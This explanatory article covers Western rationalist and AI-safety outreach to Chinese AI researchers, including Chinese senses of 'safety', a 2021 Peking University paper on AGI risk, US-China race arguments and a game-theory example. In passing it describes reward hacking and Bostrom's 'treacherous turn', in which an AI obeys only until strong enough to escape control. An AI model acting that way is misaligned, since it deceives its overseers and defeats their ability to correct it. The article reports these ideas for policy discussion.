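# Efforts to Spread Rationalist and AI-Safety Ideas among Chinese AI Researchers, and Their Critics

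## Who tried to reach whom?

Since about 2018, members of the overlapping rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities outside China, some of them Chinese, have tried to get AI researchers in China interested in the danger that advanced AI could escape human control. The researchers they hoped to reach work in universities, state-backed institutes and companies, and a few advise the Chinese government.

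### Rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a blog and forum that the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members use probability theory and research on cognitive biases to form more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively. The community was preoccupied with AI from the start. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s, when the young Yudkowsky wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent one. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. Through the 2010s, LessWrong was one of the few places where people took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

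Effective altruism (EA) began among Oxford philosophers who asked how to do the most good with limited money and time. Their early answers mostly concerned donations to help people in extreme poverty. AI became a concern later, through the argument that if the lives of future people count, human extinction would also prevent all of those lives, so even modestly reducing the chance of it would do a great deal of good. Effective altruists call threats of extinction existential risks, a term that also covers threats of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was sceptical of Yudkowsky's concerns at first, but made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to it, by Justen's count. Justen discloses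 that Coefficient Giving also funds his own employer.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the origins of AI safety, a field of research and policy work, to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It traces the field's technical agenda to a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned their philosophical worries into engineering problems. These include reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those of its training. A computer scientist can work on either problem without having any opinion about charity or cognitive bias.

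People disagree about how far the three form a single community. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the communities around effective altruism and existential risk have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with its own web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Surveys suggest looser ties, at least in how people identify themselves. The essay *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* reports that a quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2024 survey identified as effective altruists, and that 7% of respondents to that year's EA Survey had discovered the movement through LessWrong. The rationalist and effective altruist scenes overlap heavily in the San Francisco Bay Area but barely at all in some other cities. Both accounts can be right, since people may share forums, funders and arguments without identifying with the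 same movement.

The meaning of "AI safety" was also unsettled in English before anyone translated the term into Chinese. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Its author worries about what gets lost, and gives the example of an introductory course whose summary reading on AI risk covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before any existential risk. Some impressive people had finished the course apparently unaware that existential risk was a concern at all. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that it doesn't match how safety researchers and organisations talk.

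LessWrong offers a way of thinking, effective altruism offers a view about what people owe to strangers and future people, and a course on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend) covers a technical problem. These differences matter in practice because a Chinese listener might want to learn about alignment but find the other two foreign or irrelevant.

### The audience in China

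The people spreading these ideas had largely built their institutions outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who created their own intellectual community, which avoided academia's problems but also lost some of its strengths. In China, the people most worth persuading were professors. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that technology executives dominate American debates on AI policy, whereas Chinese executives have been less eager and less able to shape their country's debates, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies.

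Tsinghua University in Beijing is the main institution on the Chinese side. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, returned there from the United States in 2004 and set up the Yao Class, a very selective undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. His colleague Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, has chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs Tsinghua's centre for international security. Zhang Bo helped to start AI research at the university in 1978 and is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen are at Peking University. Zeng Yi, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on AI ethics and has briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI risks.

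Two state-backed institutes are central to AI research in Beijing and Shanghai. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit chaired by Huang, opened in 2018. It built Wudao, one of China's first large language models, and holds an annual conference where Chinese and foreign scientists meet. The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions. The Wire China notes that this complicates cooperation with BAAI. Shanghai AI Laboratory, led by the former IBM researcher Zhou Bowen, does far more safety research of its own. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits it with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and finds that BAAI has not produced much safety research, despite Huang's statements on the subject.

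The companies that train the strongest Chinese models are DeepSeek, Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. They are known abroad largely for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. As of March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 highest-ranked language models, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), which used a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Sheehan observed in 2024 that most Chinese work on frontier safety came from university groups and relatively little from leading companies, the reverse of the American pattern.

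Outreach that persuades professors does not automatically persuade the people who decide how to train and release models. Personal ties, such as those from the Yao Class, narrow the gap between the two groups only slightly. The government also no longer listens only to professors. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then President Xi Jinping within weeks of the company's breakthrough in January 2025.

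The officials who received this outreach also work for different agencies, several of which compete to lead on AI governance. The Ministry of Science and Technology issues ethical principles, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, writes the binding rules on algorithms and generated content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees research groups that evaluate models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

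### What "AI safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word for safety, 安全 (*anquan*), also means security. English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers, but a Chinese sentence often doesn't show which is meant. Sheehan translates ambiguous cases as "safety/security".

In 2021, a single issue of *Strategic Study of Chinese Academy of Engineering* ran a group of articles on AI *anquan* that would probably have been split among three different journals in English. *Development of Content Security Based on Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu and Wang, 2021) covers how to protect information and make sure that it meets political, legal and moral requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2021) is about defending networks, and treats cyberspace as a fifth domain after land,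 sea, air and space. Another article deals with AGI that escapes human control.

"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Senior Party leaders have said for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which Sheehan interprets, based on context, as a concern with national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. When Xue's committee wrote in September 2021 that AI should always remain under human control, it meant something much closer to what Yudkowsky or Bostrom would mean.

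Chinese regulation first used *anquan* in its political sense. Early rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI required *anquan* evaluations, chiefly to keep politically sensitive material from spreading. Later documents use the word more broadly. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* and listed it alongside food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity. Sheehan concludes from this placement that the Party meant large-scale public dangers rather than content. But the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, and left out loss of control. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, used both English words in the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which refers to "safety and security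 risks". Fu, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, describes two levels of Chinese concern, one of which is the everyday use of AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and city management.

A Chinese document's call for AI *anquan* is therefore weak evidence that its writers fear losing control of AI. The hazards it names are better evidence of what they fear.

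### The 2021 article by Huang, Gao and colleagues

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the AGI article in that journal issue, is the best single piece of evidence that the audience already knew the argument. Seven researchers at Peking University wrote it, the most senior being Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. Gao's name gave the paper authority because he directs a major AI laboratory and sits on high-level advisory bodies. As of 2024, he was also the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership.

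Liu and colleagues find three sources of danger in AGI: people cannot interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system with "autonomous consciousness" might be uncontrollable. Much of the rest of their paper comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They borrow his "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys only until it is strong enough not to need to. They also describe his four ways to choose an AI's motives: write down its rules or goals directly, limit its ambitions, start from an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which it works out the right standards for itself. If AI reaches an intelligence explosion, improving itself until it far surpasses human beings, they expect catastrophe by default. They also complain that Chinese academia and industry focus on developing AI and give much less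 attention to AGI security, where China trails the international frontier.

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by Liu and colleagues, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in their English editions, but Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* in Chinese. This suggests that senior Chinese scientists did not need a translator to find Bostrom, although a citation does not show which copy somebody read. Ideas also travelled in the other direction, since staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, helped to translate the paper into English.

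The same list points to an older Chinese argument, from 2018, when the machine-learning researcher Zhou Zhihua and Huang published opposing views on AGI in the magazine of the China Computer Federation. As Liu and colleagues summarise the exchange, Zhou held that mainstream researchers did not regard AGI as a goal and advised against actively pursuing it, and Huang replied that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Huang, who later signed a warning, was thus the one in favour of building AGI. In 2015 he had written hopefully of a "superbrain" that might carry humanity past its physical limits, though he allowed that it could turn out to be angel or devil.

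Others had come to the subject on their own. Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("AI risk research"), discussed how strong AI might become a major danger, argued that ethical codes and corporate self-regulation would not contain it, and called for a specialist field to study the problem. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on superintelligence. Ding translated it into English in *The Bostrom of China?* while he was a graduate student at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

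None of this amounts to a research programme. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the 2021 article meandering and perhaps conceptually confused. The article uses "consciousness" both for a desirable ability to learn and for a dangerous ability to evade control, and it recommends evolutionary algorithms as a way to instil human values shortly before conceding that this would be extremely difficult. Gao still described AGI as a distant possibility in 2024. The outreach therefore reached people who had read the books and taken the danger seriously enough to publish on it, but had not made it their work.

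### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

Sheehan and Singer and colleagues supply most of the dates up to early 2025.

- **2018:** BAAI opens in Beijing.
- **2018:** Effective altruists begin to debate whether to translate their ideas into Chinese.
- **June 2021:** Huang, Gao and colleagues publish their article on AGI risk.
- **September 2021:** A Chinese ministry's expert committee calls for AI to stay under human control.
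- **Late 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **May 2023:** Chinese academics and industry leaders sign a one-sentence international statement on extinction risk from AI.
- **June 2023:** BAAI hosts a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists.
- **October 2023:** Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- **October 2023:** Yao and other Chinese scientists join Western colleagues in Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
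- **November 2023:** China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit.
- **March 2024:** The second International Dialogue, in Beijing, proposes red lines for AI development.
- **May 2024:** Zhipu AI becomes the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in Seoul.
- **July 2024:** The Third Plenum calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan*.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases its R1 reasoning model.
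- **January 2025:** One of China's seven top officials warns at Davos against unrestrained AI competition, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports.
- **February 2025:** Leading Chinese institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris.
- **February 2026:** A commentary in the state press, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), urges developers of superintelligence to put safety first.
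- **March 2026:** China's new five-year plan appears, with a tone on AI that Caixin finds remarkably subdued.
- **Summer 2026:** Shanghai hosts the World AI Conference, with safety and governance among the subjects that Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, cover.
- **24 September 2026:** The expected date, at the time of that conference, for a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, with AI governance a possible topic.

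## Would China ignore the danger or win the race?

Foreigners who wanted to reach Chinese AI researchers usually feared either that Chinese developers would carelessly build very powerful AI with no idea how to control it, or that China would build it first and use it to dominate everyone else. Some people with either fear also hoped that the Communist Party valued control enough to welcome an international halt. Each belief implies a different policy, and by late 2026 enough had happened to check some of the predictions based on them.

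### The fear of a careless China

A careful laboratory in California protects nobody if another laboratory builds the same uncontrollable system a year later without the precautions, so any country with enough talent and chips is a reason to worry. China was an obvious concern because so few people there seemed to be working on the problem, as Huang, Gao and their co-authors themselves complained in 2021.

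Two years later Lao Mein, a Chinese LessWrong user, gave a similar report in *AI Safety in China*. Lao Mein thought a treaty restricting AI had little chance in the near term because Chinese experts did not yet believe in the danger, but also thought they could be persuaded. In Lao Mein's view, the government follows expert opinion, the elite thinks like engineers, and AI safety seems less weird to people in China than to people in the West.

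The policy that follows is to convince the experts, who would then convince the officials. Some LessWrong users doubted that a treaty required this. They thought China might sign one in return for American concessions, even if it had no safety community of its own.

### The fear of a Chinese victory

The second fear is more common in Washington and Silicon Valley. Panickssery collects examples in *China Derangement Syndrome*. Sam Altman of OpenAI warns of authoritarian states that would use AI to entrench and extend their power. Senator Ted Cruz expects an AI that carries Chinese values to become a tool of global surveillance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that liberty will not survive if Xi gets AGI first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues more narrowly that today's dictators are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because people sometimes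 refuse, and that an AI-run police state would not have this limit.

This fear supports racing, and it has shaped policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas caught on among American officials after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would hold a lasting advantage. If all three are true, the United States has to build AGI first and should hold China back in the meantime. The Biden administration tried to hold China back by restricting its access to advanced chips. By 2026 the tone was harsher. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* accuses Chinese developers of nearly closing the gap with the Party's help and by suspicious means.

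Panickssery distinguishes three things that "China wins" could mean. China might overthrow or control the American government. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system. Or it might only make itself safe from an American attempt to overthrow the Party. Most of the people he quotes seem to have the first in mind, and he thinks that fear is unfounded. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. It spends 1.7% of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. It has settled most of its border disputes in central and south-east Asia by compromise, often taking the smaller part of the territory.

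Panickssery overstates the historical case when he adds that China has never tried to topple a foreign government covertly. Under Mao it armed communist insurgents in Burma and supported others in south-east Asia. He also raises a more serious objection to his own argument. A European in 1895 could have dismissed American industrial growth because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent, yet he might have seen Americans dismantle his empire within a few decades. One of Panickssery's readers argued that if China alone had superintelligence and could take over the world easily and with near certainty, it obviously would. The same reasoning applies to other countries, so it is an argument against letting any government have such a monopoly.

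### The hope that the Party would stop

Max Tegmark, the physicist whose book *Life 3.0* Huang and Gao's group had cited, is the best-known person to hold this hope. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he says Beijing would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because the last thing the Party wants is to lose control. He says Elon Musk warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence would end up running China in place of the Party. According to Tegmark, some of the officials had never considered this and reacted strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. The story is weak evidence. CNBC got no comment on it from the Chinese foreign ministry, and China already had rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so these regulations were not its first.

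The Party's treatment of its own technology companies is better evidence. The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2025) recalls that regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group when the company grew too powerful, and then forced it to restructure. The wider crackdown hurt the industry, with the number of start-ups falling from more than 51,000 in 2018 to a projected 260 in 2024. A government willing to accept that damage might also forbid a dangerous kind of AI. But Ant was a private rival to the state's power, and a government that crushes such a rival may still want the technology for itself.

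People with this hope favour a treaty. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls on Xi and Trump to agree that nobody may develop unsafe AI. It argues that a treaty would be needed even if AGI stayed under human control, because each country might sabotage the other's projects for fear of being dominated, and the sabotage could escalate into war.

### A worked example

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how these beliefs and policies are related. Two countries each choose whether to hold back from building the most powerful AI or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

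When neither country sees any danger, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had if both had held.

Now suppose both countries believe that racing may cause a catastrophe, which would leave each with −10 instead of its other winnings. They put the chance at 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. A country that races alone can then expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1.2, and the country that holds back can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2. If both race, each can expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−10) = −1.6.

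| Choices | Payoff with no perceived risk | Expected payoff with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 | 3 |
| Race while the other holds | 4 | 1.2 |
| Hold while the other races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | −1.6 |

A country now does better by holding if the other holds (3 against 1.2), but it still does better by racing if the other races (−1.6 against −2). Mutual holding and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

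If only one country sees the danger, both race. The unworried country races because it still thinks it is in the first game. The worried country knows this and races too, because it prefers −1.6 to −2. This is true whether the worried country is America or China, so whichever one is worried has a reason to persuade the other of the danger.

Persuasion is not enough, because two frightened countries can still be stuck in a race. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than about 18% likely to do the same. Halving the two risks, to 10% and 15%, raises that threshold to 75%, so countries that are only mildly worried would need a great deal of trust, and probably inspections, before they held back. If instead the risk when both race were above one in three, and the other original numbers stayed the same, holding back would be the better choice whatever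 the other country did.

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) describes something close to that last case. He calls the contest a suicide race, in which both countries lose massively if either reaches the finish line, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Anyone who agrees with him has nothing to gain from winning. Most of those who favour racing disagree with him about the risk, so they assign different values to the outcomes.

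Aschenbrenner raises a harder objection. A government that believes AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic will also believe it is powerful enough to decide who runs the world, and will fear that any rival could quickly break out of an agreement. In the game, persuasion then raises the prize as well as the risk. If the prize for racing alone rises from 4 to above 6.25, mutual holding stops being stable even with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Telling officials that AI could be dangerous because it will be enormously powerful may therefore backfire, unless they also come to believe that the winner couldn't control it.

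Winning the race could also matter less than racers think. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist writers, asks who won the race for electricity. Perhaps Thomas Edison did, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity today. If AI is a normal technology, even a very important one, it matters little who is a year ahead. Both the case for racing and most of the case for fearing AI depend on it being unlike electricity.

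Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, prefers a different game, the stag hunt, which also has two stable outcomes. Two hunters can catch a stag together or chase hares separately, but one who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, the hares are practical uses of AI in factories and services, and America is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares. He wants both countries to hunt hares for now and go after the stag together once they understand the risks better. Those who want to race believe that one country could build superintelligence alone and win everything. Graylin's choice of game assumes that they are wrong, because a lone hunter can't catch the stag. He argues more convincingly that cooperation is easier because the two governments can watch each other's conduct and respond to it over many rounds, though this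 would no longer hold if one round were decisive.

### The draft rules of April 2023

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, and a common reply was that China would never stop. On 11 April, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which some readers took as a sign that it might. The draft required generated content to reflect socialist values. According to Huang and Curl, in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, models also had to be "accurate and true" and free of discrimination by race, faith or gender. No developer knew how to build a language model that never gets anything wrong, so strict enforcement might have stopped the technology altogether. Writing in Fortune the day the draft came out, Meyer (2023) linked it to the proposed moratorium and called for a second look at it.

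Mowshowitz (2023) went furthest, in *AI #8*, an issue of his long weekly AI newsletter, which many rationalists read. OpenAI also said that week that it was not yet training GPT-5, and he observed that the biggest American company and the biggest foreign rival had both done something "not entirely unlike a pause" for their own reasons. He conceded that the Chinese draft showed no concern about extinction and that its main motive was ideological purity. But he thought that China had its own reasons to slow down and that the draft pointed to "an eager partner in a negotiation".

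Lao Mein objected that this misread the motive and then drew far too broad a conclusion from it. Beijing was probably regulating AI because it saw the technology as a near-term threat to stability. Countries regulate their nuclear power stations too, and that is not a sign that they are ready to give up nuclear weapons. Lao Mein added that people in China were talking about how much worse Baidu's chatbot was than ChatGPT, not about the draft.

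One commenter on LessWrong accepted the description of Beijing's motives but drew the opposite conclusion. If the Party sees AI as a threat to stability, the commenter argued, then American AI is a threat too, and the Party should welcome limits on both. It wouldn't have to be motivated by concern about human extinction, as long as it committed to not building bigger models.

This reply is right that a treaty needs only overlapping interests. But it exaggerates how much American chatbots threaten the Party, which can block them. OpenAI was refusing Chinese phone numbers anyway. China's generative AI rules also mainly governed the content that AI services provided to the Chinese public. One contributor to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* expected developers to move into regulatory "safe zones", such as tools for industry and administration, where the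 government would encourage them. The final version of the rules, in force from August 2023, exempted research and products that companies did not offer to the public, so China could train the largest model in the world without breaking them.

Lawyers and China specialists did expect the rules to slow Chinese AI. *A Red Flag*, a note published by Harvard's law and technology journal, interprets them as a deliberate decision to slow down, made mainly for domestic political reasons. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* says the final text offers the industry encouragement, but argues that such extensive content control makes models worse and could stall their development.

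Later events count against the inference. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into periods that follow the country's economic growth and technological confidence. A crackdown from 2020 to late 2022 was followed by a "Catch-Up Era", lasting until early 2025, in which the government loosened its restrictions to revive growth. The rules that Mowshowitz read as a near-pause came out at the start of this looser period, and DeepSeek released R1 before it ended. Beijing's attitude to AI evidently changes with its circumstances, so one set of rules is weak evidence of what it would sign several years later.

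The nuclear comparison is also relevant to enforcement. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how a superintelligence treaty might fail in China, assumes China would be willing to sign and asks who would enforce the treaty. The two main AI regulators enforce rules through campaigns, selectively and unevenly. China's civil nuclear industry, by contrast, is by most accounts a regulatory success, with competent regulators, some transparency and outside oversight. Regulating power stations gives a country inspectors and habits that a treaty could use, though it does not show that the country wants to disarm.

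### How the forecasts turned out

In 2025, after DeepSeek's breakthrough, a LessWrong user published *Why were we wrong about China and AI?*, which listed confident predictions by people the community respects and demanded that they admit their mistakes. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against the development of AGI, had said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A user called Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete with the United States on AGI. The list also quoted Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and the journalist Garrison Lovely. The author complained that people had argued for slowing Western AI on the assumption that only Western laboratories mattered, then fell silent when that assumption turned out to be wrong.

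The list cannot show how often the community was wrong, because its author chose the quotations. He credited a few people, including Lao Mein, with better predictions or an open mind. The list also combines three claims that have fared very differently: that China could not catch up, that China was not racing for AGI, and that China would agree to a pause.

The first claim has held up poorly. Eva_B's version was wrong about resources. Leahy replied in the comments that he had been describing the situation at the time, and compared himself to someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession and got the blame in 2008. He said the world had since become worse, partly because people had started a race by talking about one, which he had been trying to prevent. This is a fair account of what he meant. But a pause would have to last for years, so the argument for one on these grounds depended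 on China staying behind for that long, which a description of the situation in 2023 could not establish. Some commenters defended a weaker version, that China lacks computing power, which has held up.

The second claim is harder to judge because the two sides never agreed on what racing means. Lovely said the post had misread him. It quoted the Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article about a congressional commission's report urging the United States to race for AGI. One of the commissioners told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Lovely pointed out that the 793-page report offered no evidence for this and mentioned AGI only in its recommendations. He had not said that China was definitely not racing. When the post's author asked what would change his mind, he suggested a dramatic step, such as the government concentrating a large share of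 the country's computing power in a national project. The author thought this was quibbling and that China had caught up, whether or not it was called racing.

Another commenter asked for evidence that Chinese companies were trying to build AGI, as opposed to making useful products and keeping up with the West. The author answered that their models were as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But a company can build an excellent language model without believing in superintelligence. A commenter summarised the Yudkowsky quotation as a claim that China, for its own selfish reasons, would prefer narrow AI that the Party could control to general AI, and DeepSeek's success doesn't refute this claim.

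Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist with a large following among rationalists, had offered a more detailed account, based partly on the physicist Steve Hsu's reports after a trip to China. As Lovely quotes him in the same discussion, Gwern described a research culture in which people avoid daring leaps but do superb follow-up work once they have a clear target and government backing. On this view, China is a fast follower that reproduces others' advances soon after they appear. Gwern also thought there was no race, because the Chinese were quietly confident that they could catch up a few years later if anything important happened, and nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without orders from the top.

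Lovely thought the first half still held after DeepSeek, whose models were impressive but did not surpass the best American ones. He was less sure of the second half, and thought DeepSeek had made the Party more interested in AGI. Hsu's own account of his trip was already less reassuring than Gwern's. He reported quiet confidence that China would not fall far behind in a race for AGI, and he mentioned national plans for chips and data centres.

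If China is a fast follower that depends on the leader, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the usual objection to a pause would be much weaker. But this holds only if China would stop once it caught up. It would have to decide whether to stop much sooner if it were three months behind rather than three years.

Nobody has tested the third claim, that China would agree to a pause. The post's author told his critics that they now had proof that China was not pausing. They had proof only that China would not pause alone while American companies continued, and hardly anyone had predicted that it would. The hope was always for a mutual halt, and AI governance was only a possible topic even for the summit between Trump and Xi expected in September 2026.

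### Models and computing power

China has caught up much more in models than in the hardware behind them. Graylin estimated in 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. He also noted that in April four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. The ranking probably favours cheap models, and he says the new Chinese ones cost about a tenth as much as American ones.

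Chinese models lead among open-weight models. Graylin reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had been downloaded more than 700 million times, and that developers had built more than 180,000 models from them. The best closed models are American, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind them.

The difference in computing power is far larger. In late 2025 Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated that America's total advantage was about ten to one and growing, and that it was worth a year or two of progress. American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and he saw nothing equivalent in China. Graylin also describes China's build-out as a fraction of the size of America's, and says its chips are still one or two generations behind the best Western ones. Electricity is not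 the obstacle, since China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

China has much less computing power than the United States but is only a few months behind. Alexander's explanation is that new methods developed in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen. He finds no strong evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot uses computing power more efficiently than American companies do. Graylin objects to the emphasis on theft, writing that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers and that laboratories everywhere train models on the output of other models. Both explanations are consistent with China being a fast follower, which can skip the failed experiments that the leader had to run.

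Rankings of individual models also leave out some of the advantages of computing power. A country with ten times as much can run many more copies of a model at once and try many more ideas for the next one. If AI systems come to do most AI research, that difference could matter more than the two- or three-month gap between the countries' best models.

### Could safety rules cost America its lead?

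American opponents of AI regulation often say that it would let China win the AI race. Alexander estimated the cost of the bills under discussion in 2025, which would require large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Two nonprofits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets of around $5 million and $15 million by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI to do the work itself, a thousandth of the $25 billion he gave as the minimum cost of training GPT-6. People inside AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of demands. By these figures, an American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the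 size.

Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that safety work can't be separated so neatly from the rest of a company, because every extra evaluation requires more coordination and slows the whole organisation. Alexander replied that his 1% figure already covered this, since it was ten times the direct cost of testing. But the figure comes from asking a few people, and he converts all of it into computing power, where America has a large margin. Delay reduces America's lead in time instead. If Chinese models are only two or three months behind, a rule that held up every American release by a month would use up a third or more of that lead, however many chips American companies owned.

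His comparison of safety rules with chip exports is more convincing. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China, America would add only about twice as much. No safety rule under discussion would have reduced America's advantage by nearly that much. Some people who attacked safety rules for helping China also wanted to sell it the chips.

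Graylin disagrees about the chips because he thinks denying them to China only speeds up its efforts to make its own. He would restrict exports only where there is a real military or terrorist threat. But he also reports that when Washington allowed sales of one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing made its companies ask for permission to buy it, and according to the American commerce secretary, none had been sold. This fits Alexander's view better than Graylin's, since Beijing seems to want self-sufficiency in chips whatever the Americans are willing to sell.

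Alexander even thinks safety rules might help the United States. Laws that make companies secure their models against theft also keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location, which safety advocates want for monitoring a future pause, would be harder to smuggle. Rules that prevented a small disaster could spare the industry a panicked overreaction like the one after 9/11.

Alexander accepts that a full pause would favor China, even if both countries observed it. America is mostly working on building AI, while China is still mostly working on making the chips. If a treaty stopped both from training larger models, Chinese engineers could keep improving their chips, and China would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. He expects China to be able to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035, and probably to pull ahead after that. A fair treaty would have to wait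 five or ten years for China to finish this work, restrict its chip-making as well, or compensate the United States in some other way. On these assumptions, Beijing could have a good reason to sign a pause even if it did not fear AI, but Washington would find it hard to accept the terms that attracted Beijing.

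## Should the ideas have been translated into Chinese?

One way to explain the dangers of AI to Chinese researchers is to translate the books and essays that persuaded people in English. In March 2018 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that the movement should put off most translation, and should wait longest with Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

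He had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese and had supervised a full-time researcher studying the country. His advice was about effective altruism as a whole, but others later applied it to books about AI.

### Why Todd wanted to wait

Todd worried mainly about lock-in, meaning that a bad first impression of an idea may be very hard to correct later. This had happened to his own organisation, 80,000 Hours. Many people thought it was mainly about "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, although its staff had said many times that other careers usually did more good. Old articles stay online, and readers seldom revise what they first learned. In China, he also saw a risk that the government would censor the subject.

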